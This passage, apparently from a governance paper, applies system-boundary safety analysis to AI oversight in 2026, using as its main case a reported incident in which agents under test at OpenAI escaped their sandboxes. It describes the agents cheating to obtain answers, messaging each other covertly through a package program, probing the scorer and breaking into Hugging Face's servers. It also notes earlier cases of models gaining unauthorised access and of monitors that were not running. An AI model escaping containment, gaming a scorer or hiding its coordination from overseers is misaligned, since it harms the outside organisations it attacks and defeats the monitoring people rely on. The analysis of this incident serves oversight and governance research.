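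A company has this control only over its own work. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said publicly that the industry should slow down. Neither could slow the industry alone, and a company that paused while its rivals continued might lose years of work without making anyone safer.

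Financial commitments limit the choice further. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Its managers can still legally stop a training run, but the company has to pay for much of that capacity for years.

A laboratory can also give up control of a model by publishing its weights, the numbers that make the model work. It can change or withdraw a model kept on its own servers, but once the weights are published, anyone with a copy can keep running it. Publication would therefore move the model outside the laboratory's system boundary for most practical purposes.

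### What the European Commission controls

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers directly, without first persuading a national government or winning a lawsuit, although a company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

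Before the Commission's powers took effect, Chatham House described regulators who relied on voluntary access or on what developers chose to report, and who lacked the computers and specialists to test frontier models themselves. The Commission has since gained a legal right to evaluate models, but that right doesn't provide the staff to do it. In STAMP's terms, the Commission has a new control action but may still lack enough feedback.

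It is disputed whether the European Commission's powers cover tests that a laboratory runs before release. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research excludes them. The question became urgent after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The best-known case is the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

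The text of the AI Act offers some support to both sides. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under the same clause, however, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Act's duties for the most powerful models extend to risks that come from developing them. An agent that escapes into someone else's servers has reached the real world, but nobody meant to test it there, so it is unclear whether the exception helps the Commission.

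If the lawyers are right, pre-release testing is part of the Commission's environment, and the Commission has to plan for accidents it can't prevent. Otherwise, testing belongs inside its boundary. In either case, the Commission may have some indirect control, because a laboratory that wants to sell in Europe has a reason to keep it satisfied. An answer may come fairly soon. On 4 December 2026, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

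### What the US federal government controls

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order created no licensing requirement. Taken alone, the framework lets the government persuade developers but not compel them. It is also opaque because, as Chesterman notes, the process for measuring the models is classified.

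The government used a stronger power the same month. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. That seems a fair description of the incentives, though not of the law. A company is unlikely to treat the government's next request as optional after seeing a rival's best products forced off the market for 19 days.

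Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that, at most laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. This is true of evaluators but too strong for governments. The Commerce Department, also an outsider, forced Anthropic to withdraw models it had already released. But such an order gives the government no control over how a company trains its next model.

Federal control also changes with the administration. Chesterman writes that the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, and that the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. An analyst who drew the federal government's boundary in January 2025 would have had to redraw it within months.

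Congress could make the arrangement more durable, but OpenAI and Anthropic want different things from Congress. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposal a federal centre would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The evaluation would mostly serve as feedback to the government. Anthropic proposed a regime closer to aviation, which would give the government direct control over deployment by letting it block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

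### What the states and the courts control

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The state legislature could impose these duties on its own authority, so its control over disclosure is direct. It depends on others for enforcement, since only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, and must do so in court. The law also lets developers decide whether to release a model.

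States can also sue under older laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, California sued over the Hugging Face break-in, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

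This suit partly gets around the dispute in Europe. California doesn't have to show that a special AI law covers pre-release testing if it can convince a court that OpenAI's carelessness endangered the public. If it wins, every laboratory in the state will have to rethink its test environments. But the court will be judging a test that ended months ago.

Courts make the final decision in many of these disputes, including those over whether federal policy can displace state law, and their orders bind both companies and governments. But they cannot choose their cases, so even their direct control depends on someone else bringing one. They also hear mainly from the parties to a case. Aligica and Tarko describe the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's argument that judges are more likely to make mistakes when a ruling affects many people who are not represented, and that past some point they should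 leave the matter to politics or the market. A ruling on how a laboratory may test its models could well be such a case, since it would affect other developers, their customers and the people the tests protect.

### What evaluators and civil society control

Outside evaluators test models or inspect a laboratory's safety work. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give some evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the plan to banking, where supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.

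Rosenbacke and colleagues find that bank supervisors have three advantages over an evaluator who has a desk at an AI laboratory and a right to publish. First, a bank does not pay its supervisor, or at least cannot stop paying after a disagreement. Second, the supervisor has a known series of steps to follow, from a question to a warning to an order. Third, the supervisor can act at the end of that series, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Without these, evaluators improve what others know but can influence the laboratory only by persuasion. A laboratory could give them direct control without any new law by agreeing in a contract to let them halt certain actions.

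Even if evaluators had direct authority, they would have to use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A control structure drawn beforehand would have shown that the regulator had a direct means of controlling the bank.

Civil society covers campaigners, researchers, professional bodies and the public. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), which proposes its own division of responsibilities for AI, assigns these groups criticism, feedback and democratic pressure, none of which binds a laboratory. The groups have more power when they act through legislatures and courts. Voters can replace a legislature, which can pass a law, and people who say that a product harmed them can sue. OpenAI faced more than a dozen private lawsuits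 in October 2026, in addition to those from the states.

Under the narrow meaning of control, evaluators and campaigners do not count as controllers, and each remaining form of direct control applies to a different stage of a model's life.

| Actor | Lever in late 2026 | Strength of control |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Train, test, release, shelve or withdraw their own models | Direct, but largely lost once the weights are public; none over rivals |
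| European Commission | Evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, fine providers | Direct within the EU market; disputed for testing before release |
| US federal government | Export controls | Direct, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models showed; varies with the administration |
| US federal government | Voluntary access to models before release | Persuasive in form, with the threat of stronger measures behind it |
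| US states | Disclosure duties, such as those in California's SB 53 | Direct for setting the duties; dependent on courts for penalties |
| US states | Lawsuits against developers | Dependent on courts, and usually after the harm |
| Courts | Binding orders, damages, rulings on who may regulate | Direct once someone brings a case |
| Outside evaluators | Test, warn, publish | Persuasive, and reliant on access that laboratories grant |
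| Civil society | Criticism, campaigns, public pressure | Persuasive |
| Civil society | Private lawsuits, votes | Dependent on courts and legislatures |

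## How would a laboratory, a regulator and a civil society group each draw the same system?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the European Commission and campaigners could each have affected a different set of the conditions behind the break-in, and to different degrees. Applying Leveson's rule from each position therefore produces three systems. How much they overlap depends largely on how much control counts as "some control".

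### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, in sandboxes, which are virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI did not intend the agents to contact each other or use the open internet. It had also left off some of the safeguards it puts on its public products, to measure what the models could do without them.

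Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They found they could leave each other messages in the program that supplied their software packages, and they used weaknesses in that program to reach the internet.

Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents seem to have aimed mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Most already had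 the right answer through cheating, but believed that the scorer would reject an answer reached by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July, after an alert on its own systems. It told the public on 21 July.

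OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. According to its technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the package program on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests three days later, when the leaders in charge of the response still didn't understand that the agents had been communicating. OpenAI has monitors that check its models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

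### The rule as a set

Leveson's earlier wording of the rule suits this case because it starts from the conditions related to an accident. Let *R* be the set of conditions relevant to the loss. The score *c*(*i*, *r*) measures how much control actor *i* has over condition *r* in *R*: 0 for none, 1 for persuasive control, 2 for dependent or delayed control, and 3 for direct control.

The analyst then chooses a threshold *t*, which is the lowest score that counts as "some control". The actor's system contains every condition that reaches the threshold:

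*S*(*i*, *t*) = { *r* in *R* : *c*(*i*, *r*) ≥ *t* }

The rest of *R* is the actor's environment. Raising the threshold can remove conditions from an actor's system but never add any.

The table shows scores on eight conditions for OpenAI, the European Commission and an imaginary campaign group. The group has no access to laboratories and suffered no harm from the attack that it could sue over. The scores are illustrative judgements about what each could do in December 2026, and a reader may reasonably disagree with several.

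| Condition | Laboratory | European Commission | Civil society group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test isolation | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring during tests | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Outside evaluators' access | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Legal reach over pre-release testing | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalties | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Public disclosure | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| The attacked platform's own security | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rivals' pace | 1 | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI scores 3 for each condition it could change by its own decision. After the attack, for example, it removed the package program from its research sandboxes and made monitoring compulsory whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. The score reflects OpenAI's power to decide, whether or not it used that power well. The isolation failed partly because the package program, which another company had written, contained flaws that its maker didn't know about.

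OpenAI had similar power over what the outside investigators could see. It set the range of dates they could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation covered seven agreed questions and left out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. But OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six when the investigators needed more data. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing.

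The Decoder reported that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' findings. If an evaluator with METR's access can only make requests, a campaign group with no access should score no higher than 1.

The Commission scores 2 for the conditions that OpenAI controls directly, because it has to work through a legal procedure. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews, the Commission's AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient. It then sent both companies questions about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. On 6 December, almost five months after the attack, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*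 (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

The Commission scores 3 for penalties because it can fine companies. Its 2 for legal reach is less certain because there is a dispute over whether the AI Act covers such tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this issue in October. The Commission can argue for a broad reading, but it would need the courts to agree or the EU's legislators to amend the Act.

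The campaign group scores 2 for disclosure because it can publish whatever it likes but depends on others for information. Pressure can also take time to work. In late July, Fortune (2026) described security researchers and executives pressing OpenAI to share what it had learned. OpenAI published its full technical report about four weeks later, but Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it still had not disclosed everything.

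The pace of rivals is the item on the list least connected to the attack, but it is included because a laboratory that stops to repair its tests may fall behind. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack and reported significant costs and delays to its research.

### What the threshold changes

Overlap is the number of conditions that the laboratory's and the Commission's systems share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It runs from 0, when the systems share no conditions, to 1, when they have all the same conditions.

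| Threshold | Laboratory's system | Commission's system | Group's system | Overlap of laboratory and Commission | Conditions in nobody's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 3, direct control only | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Legal reach, platform's security, rivals' pace |
| *t* = 2, help or delay allowed | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.67 | Platform's security, rivals' pace |
| *t* = 1, persuasion allowed | 7 | 8 | 6 | 0.88 | None |

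At the strictest threshold, OpenAI's system and the Commission's have no conditions in common. OpenAI's includes isolation, monitoring, evaluators' access and disclosure, while the Commission's includes only penalties. At the loosest threshold, the two systems differ only in whether they include the platform's security. Both comparisons use the same scores, so two analysts could agree about who can do what and still draw systems with no conditions in common.

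Much of the apparent disagreement between actors is therefore about what counts as "some control". The Commission's own systems show this most clearly. Its system at the strictest threshold contains one of the eight conditions in its system at the loosest, an overlap of 0.13. Those two systems differ more than the Commission's and OpenAI's systems do at either of the two looser thresholds.

The threshold also affects who seems to have the most to do. OpenAI's system is the largest at *t* = 3, but at *t* = 2 the Commission's is larger because it contains everything in OpenAI's system plus legal reach and penalties. Without misstating any fact, a company could choose the looser threshold to emphasise the regulator's responsibility, or a regulator could choose the stricter one to emphasise the company's.

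Some of the differences come from unequal power and would remain at any threshold. The campaign group has the smallest system in every row.

Leveson and Thomas's wording is compatible with all three thresholds. "Some control", taken literally, could mean *t* = 1, but their narrower definition of control fits *t* = 2 better. They also suggest that something only partially controlled belongs to the environment, which would make the threshold 3.

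The middle threshold, *t* = 2, seems the most useful here. At *t* = 1 the Commission's system contains all eight conditions, which leaves none in its environment to plan around. It would have to treat Hugging Face's security as part of its own system, though it can only recommend improvements. At *t* = 3 the campaign group has no system to analyse, although publicity probably did affect how much OpenAI disclosed. However, *t* = 2 doesn't distinguish a power that works within a week from one that takes five years, and during an attack that difference could matter more than any other.

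### How sensitive the results are

Some scores could easily be one point higher. OpenAI can challenge a fine in court, for instance, and a court's help would justify a 2 for penalties instead of a 1. OpenAI's system at *t* = 2 would then grow from four conditions to five, and its overlap with the Commission's would rise from 0.67 to 0.83. As a customer, OpenAI could have asked Hugging Face to improve its security. Raising its score for that from 0 to 1 would make the two systems identical at *t* = 1.

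The legal dispute over testing has a much larger effect. If the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests, the Commission could only use persuasion on isolation, monitoring, evaluators' access, disclosure and penalties, so all five scores would fall to 1. Its system at *t* = 2 would shrink from six conditions to one, legal reach, which it could still try to change by proposing an amendment. The overlap with OpenAI's system would fall from 0.67 to 0, and penalties would become another condition in nobody's system. The scores would be roughly the same for the week of the attack, because the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers.

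At *t* = 1, the same ruling would leave all eight conditions in the Commission's system, because the Commission can try to persuade people whatever the law says. This threshold is therefore a poor guide to what a regulator can do, since the regulator's system is the same size with or without legal powers.

The choice of conditions also affects the results. The eight conditions leave out how OpenAI trained its models, although OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during training that contributed to the main model in the attack. If training were a ninth condition, scored 3 for OpenAI and 2 for the Commission, the overlap at *t* = 2 would rise slightly, to 0.71. Splitting isolation into two conditions, keeping agents off the internet and keeping them apart from each other, would also give an overlap of 0.71. The counts treat every condition as equally important,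 so an analyst can enlarge an actor's system just by describing its work in more detail.

OpenAI's control over disclosure gives it some influence over the list. An outsider who had only METR's report would learn little about the warnings in May and June, because OpenAI had put most of that period out of scope. OpenAI later described the warnings in its own reports. Until a company discloses such warnings, a regulator or campaigner may leave a condition out of *R* because they have never heard of it.

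### The hazard each actor would write

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* gives a template for writing a hazard, which names the system, then the condition to prevent, then the losses it could lead to. The handbook advises against the word "unsafe" because the analyst is supposed to explain what makes the condition unsafe. All three actors can start from the same loss, in which an outside organisation loses control of its private systems or data.

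At *t* = 2, they might write these hazards:

| Actor | System | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | OpenAI's model testing, including what it shows to outsiders | Agents under test can act on computers outside the test environment |
| European Commission | The supervision of model testing by companies that sell in the EU | A company tests highly capable models without effective containment, and nobody makes it correct this |
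| Civil society group | Public information about model testing | Serious failures in testing stay hidden from people who could press for changes |

OpenAI's hazard is the closest to the loss. It existed by 26 May, when agents had already reached the internet without permission, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's servers. The matching constraint is that agents under test must not act on computers outside the test environment.

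Leveson and Thomas also recommend a constraint for when the hazard occurs anyway. For OpenAI, it would be to detect agents that get out and stop them before they harm anyone. The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so OpenAI had about three days to do this. It began stopping the tests on 19 July. Under its new procedure for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, but this would help only if the alert reached them in time.

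The Commission's hazard covers every company it supervises, including those that haven't had an accident yet, so it might still exist at another laboratory even if OpenAI fixed its own sandboxes perfectly. It also includes the possibility, which OpenAI's version leaves out, that the regulator knows about weak containment and does nothing.

The link between the campaign group's hazard and the loss is longer and less certain. If OpenAI had published the early warnings, outsiders might have persuaded it to stop the tests. But its own leaders didn't understand the warnings, so better disclosure rules alone might not have helped in July. Such rules could do more to prevent a second accident, because other laboratories can learn from a published report.

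These hazards change with the threshold. At *t* = 3 the Commission can write a hazard only about penalties, such as a company breaking the law without being fined. An unpunished violation could contribute to a break-in by weakening deterrence, but it would be a strange place to begin analysing one. The campaign group could not write a hazard at all, because a hazard is a state of a system and the group's system would be empty. At *t* = 1 the group's system would include containment and monitoring, and its hazard might be much like the Commission's.

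### Adding the attacked platform

The first three analyses left out Hugging Face, although it was the victim and directly controlled one of the conditions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the weaknesses that had let the attackers in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. It did all this before it knew that OpenAI was involved.

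On the same scale, Hugging Face might score 3 for its own security and 3 for disclosure, since it announced the attack without needing OpenAI's permission. It might score 2 for penalties, because it reported the attack to law enforcement but would need the authorities or a court to act. It would score 1 each for isolation, monitoring, evaluators' access and the law, because it could try to persuade others about them, and 0 for rivals' pace. These scores are as rough as the others.

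Hugging Face's system would then contain two conditions at *t* = 3, three at *t* = 2 and seven at *t* = 1. The other three actors' counts stay the same. Only rivals' pace is now outside all four systems at *t* = 2, and only rivals' pace and legal reach are at *t* = 3. At *t* = 2, Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems share only disclosure out of six conditions in total, an overlap of 0.17.

Hugging Face's hazard might be that a file uploaded by a stranger can take control of its computers. This was a hazard before OpenAI's agents found it, since a human attacker could have used the same weakness. The loss in July required both companies' hazards, because the agents had to get out of OpenAI's systems and into Hugging Face's.

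Each company is therefore part of the other's worst-case environment. OpenAI should assume that agents that escape will find someone with weak security, and Hugging Face should assume that capable attackers will arrive, whether or not a laboratory lost control of them. Either company could have prevented this loss by enforcing its own constraint, though if only Hugging Face had done so, the agents might have attacked somebody else. Analysts who include only one company can still find a sufficient remedy, but they may miss an easier one.

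Hugging Face would probably also have started with a different list of conditions. On 16 July it did not know which model was behind the attack, and suggested that the attackers might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used one with freely available weights. At that point it would have had no reason to include the isolation of a laboratory's tests, which is the first condition on the list here.

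Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, would have included a condition in its system that the other actors might have overlooked. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. The companies behind the commercial models control those safeguards directly, so this condition could belong in a laboratory's system even though only the victim had noticed it.

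Other companies could join the analysis for similar reasons. The maker of the package program could fix the program's flaws. The agents also used an application owned by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal as a base for the attack. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer had left part of the application open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. If the exposed application were a ninth condition, it would probably be in nobody's system at *t* = 2, even with four actors, until someone added the customer to the analysis.

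Rivals' pace is harder to assign to an actor. Hugging Face always controlled its own security, so that can be assigned by adding Hugging Face, which the three-actor analysis left out. But no company controls the pace of the whole industry, so adding Anthropic would account only for Anthropic's pace. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have capabilities comparable to those behind the attack. Hugging Face will have to plan for agents from laboratories that none of these actors can slow down.

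## Do analysts and stakeholders in fact draw different models?

The scores for the Hugging Face break-in show that different actors would draw different systems if each followed Leveson's rule, but they can't show what real people do. One small study in the Netherlands comes fairly close to testing this, because staff from three kinds of organisation marked up a map of the same system. Published models of AI systems add some indirect evidence, since their boundaries differ widely and few were chosen on the basis of who controls what.

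### Three groups and one map

De Troya and colleagues studied Avola, software that a Dutch city uses for welfare eligibility and that an outside company, Bizzomate, built. Avola applies rules taken from the law rather than learning patterns from data. The city lists it in a public online register meant to tell residents which algorithms the city uses and how it supervises them. The researchers wanted to know how much of the system an outsider could reconstruct from the register, and what people in different roles could add.

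Eight people took part in the study. Four worked for the city and two for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city. The other two came from civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. Six of the eight attended the mapping workshops: two of the city's staff and all four outsiders. Avola's product owner, who manages its development for the city, gave an interview but did not attend the workshops. Nobody from Bizzomate took part, because the study was mainly about the register.

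The city's staff had one workshop, and the ombudsman and civil society staff had another. Each lasted three hours and began with a short talk about an STPA of a different welfare system. Participants then received a large paper map of Avola, which the researchers had drafted from the register, other documents and interviews. They annotated it alone for 40 minutes, then compared their annotations for another 40. Afterwards the researchers merged the six annotated maps into one, with a colour for each group, and did the rest of the STPA themselves.

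The civil society staff mostly added places to complain. The register mentioned the city's own complaints procedure, and the staff added the data protection authority, the civil courts, the ombudsman and the AI Act. The register also listed two risk assessments, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights. The staff asked who had taken part in them, whether the city had done them more than once, and whether the results still applied to the version of Avola in use. They also asked which body held Bizzomate to account.

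The city's staff added the politicians above them. They explained that the aldermen had commissioned both Avola and the register, and relied on the risk assessments when deciding whether to approve such systems. Above the aldermen, the staff placed the city council, the interior ministry and both houses of parliament.

The ombudsman's staff added the least, only a few youth support organisations and counsellors who could help residents. They also objected to the exercise. One said the ombudsman's work is about the human interest and called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking". The other noted that the meeting between a resident and a caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

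People in different roles therefore added different things. Separate workshops can explain only part of this, because the ombudsman and civil society staff were in the same one. They had the same map and questions and shared their ideas in a joint session, but their additions still had little in common.

### Did the differences follow control?

The staff who maintain a city's register mostly did not apply Leveson's rule from their own position. They have no control over the city's aldermen, let alone over parliament, so the rule would have placed all these bodies in the environment. The staff instead included them in the model as the people who control the staff's own work.

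The civil society additions fit the rule a little better, since a campaign group can file a complaint or a lawsuit, although someone else decides the outcome. But such groups also know these channels from their daily work. Each group's knowledge and role explain its additions at least as well as its control does.

The study's worksheet may have encouraged this. Its 11 questions included where participants would place themselves on the map, which components they were connected to, and what was missing. None was about what they could control. One was specifically whether the map left out anything about complaints procedures, which may have prompted some of the interest in complaints. But the city's staff had the same worksheet and mainly added political bodies.

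The participants also never drew a boundary between the system and its environment, and nobody asked them to. They added parts to a map that someone else had begun. The study therefore shows which parts people think of, which isn't quite the same as showing where they would draw the boundary. Starting from a shared map probably made their versions more alike than if they had started from blank sheets.

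The workshops included only two people from each group, so some of the differences could be between individuals rather than groups. Avola is also much simpler to oversee than frontier AI. One city commissioned it, one company built it, and one national parliament has authority over both. Disagreement might be greater where nobody commissioned the whole arrangement, but the Dutch study gives no way to estimate how much.

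Counting additions to the map would also underrate some participants. One of the ombudsman's staff raised the possibility that a check against government records could fail because the records were out of date, and the researchers built their first loss scenario on this. In it, Avola makes a wrong recommendation from old data, the caseworker trusts it because the software is supposed to simply apply the law, and an eligible person loses their benefits. A civil society participant contributed to the same scenario by pointing out that the register couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers make decisions. For instance, they may have too little time to disagree with Avola.

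De Troya and colleagues conclude that they could not have found these hazards from the register alone. This is plausible, but besides talking to participants, they also read the city's internal assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. In it, the city was asked how it measured errors and answered that they happen but are too marginal to quantify. This supports another loss scenario, in which nobody adds up the complaints and so nobody notices that Avola keeps making the same mistake. The researchers found that answer through access to a document, and it depended little on a participant's point of view.

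### A boundary around the company

Carlucci and colleagues drew their system boundary around the whole organisation of a generic AI developer. This follows from their version of Leveson's rule, in which the only stakeholders are the developers and the company's executives.

The six losses on their list are correspondingly narrow: intellectual property, ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the company's own code and infrastructure. None is a death or an injury outside the company. If OpenAI had used this list for the break-in, the data taken from Hugging Face would have counted as a loss only through its effect on OpenAI's reputation or legal position.

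Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes. They treat society as a higher-level stakeholder with its own system, which the developer's outputs affect. If someone steals a model, the company loses intellectual property, while society may face the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology. They keep the two levels separate because mixing them would blur the boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce actionable requirements.

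This is close to Leveson's reasoning about the chemical plant, and both depend on somebody also analysing the larger system.

The government is outside this boundary, but its laws still enter the analysis. Alongside their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues used a related method to check whether the published rules for AI companies form a complete control structure. They compiled a description of a generic developer from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, company risk reports, and laws such as California's SB 53. They set out this description in 21 rows, each meant to identify a controller, its control action, the process it controls and the feedback it receives. The resulting model has 15 controllers, all inside the company, including staff, AI monitors and security mechanisms. The regulator appears only as the recipient of incident reports.

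The review found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For four of the control actions, the published record doesn't identify anyone who carries them out:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive internal resources a model may use
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use, and writing the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model's work when confidence in it drops
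- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, for imminent threats, 24 hours

Carlucci and colleagues also report an imbalance. In the record, a senior safety officer can allow temporary use of a model inside the company before a full audit, but nobody has matching power to cut deployment back. This finding looks weaker than the others because, according to one of their own 21 rows, the same officer can restrict the scope of deployment.

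They don't claim that these jobs go undone, since a company may have assigned them without saying so publicly. But an outsider who wants to draw a boundary around what people control has to know who controls what. One analyst might give the power to pause an AI model to the safety officer, another to the board, and a third to the security team, and all three analysts' models would be consistent with the published record. Analysts could avoid some of these disagreements if AI companies said who does which job.

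Even when the same four researchers model one company with one outer boundary, the model depends heavily on the method. Their model based on a review of published frameworks has 15 controllers, while the STPA model in the same paper has three: the safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent. A third method, which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into an accident, produces a model with six activities and treats policy-setting as background. The senior safety officer, who can authorise the use of an AI model, is a controller in the first model but not in the second.

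### Narrower boundaries

Barrett and colleagues drew a smaller system, in which people oversee an operating process that contains AI. They left out company management, regulation and the effects of separate AI systems on each other because they wanted to begin with a simple but fundamental case. They don't argue that the excluded parties are beyond anyone's control. Sean Fillingham worked on both this paper and Carlucci and colleagues' paper, so the difference between their boundaries probably comes more from the papers' different purposes than from a disagreement about STAMP.

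Barrett and colleagues later treat regulators as a cause of accidents. In their first loss scenario for the human controller, safety constraints are missing because regulators have not supplied any or have made them too vague to apply. They suggest this might happen because AI develops faster than regulation, governments disagree about acceptable risk, or nobody feels responsible for setting the limits. But their model gives the regulator no control actions, so an analyst can't use it to examine which regulatory actions came too late or were never taken.

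The worked example is a national intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag bomb plots. An appendix describes the arrangement under the heading "System Boundaries" but doesn't state where the system ends. The analysis starts from one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area. It later treats privacy as a danger because an agent trained to value it might fail to flag a plot. A civil liberties group would probably have listed the loss of privacy at the start, so it would disagree with the analysts about the losses before either had drawn a boundary. It might then have seen the agent's reluctance to flag messages as a safeguard.

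*From Silos to Systems*, an older paper that first appeared in 2024, follows Leveson's rule more closely. Its three cases are a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The researchers asked developers and users what they could control. Developers said they could choose the data and the design but had little control over what a model learned internally. The researchers therefore drew boundaries around the work of building and using each model rather than around the model itself.

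In the storyboard case, they found that "use of the demo" defined the system too vaguely, because nobody could tell which hazards were controllable within it. They narrowed the system to making and publishing a particular storyboard. There, the artist chooses the prompts, safety filters check them, and somebody decides whether to publish the result.

Some models differed because the workplaces they described differed. The sepsis warning is feedback to the doctor if the hospital lets doctors ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software is in effect controlling the doctor. Analysts at two such hospitals could both be right in drawing the control arrow between software and doctor in opposite directions.

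Besides control, the paper's guide asks analysts to consider how much information they have about each part and what goal existing regulations or policies set for the analysis. Considering available information is realistic, but it makes the boundary depend partly on the analyst's access. For the insulin algorithm, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the sepsis system, there was one preliminary meeting and a published article. An analyst with better access could include more in the system, even if the people involved and their powers were the same.

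This would be a poor guide for overseeing frontier AI, because the laboratories decide much of what outsiders can find out. An analyst who followed it could leave part of a laboratory outside the system because the laboratory had kept that part secret. Carlucci and colleagues handled missing information better by keeping the unknown parts inside the boundary and marking them as absent from the public record.

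*From Silos to Systems* did not focus its system boundaries on governance. Some governance appears in the storyboard case, where an analyst inside the company sets safety requirements for the training data, but regulators are outside the boundary.

### Models with government inside

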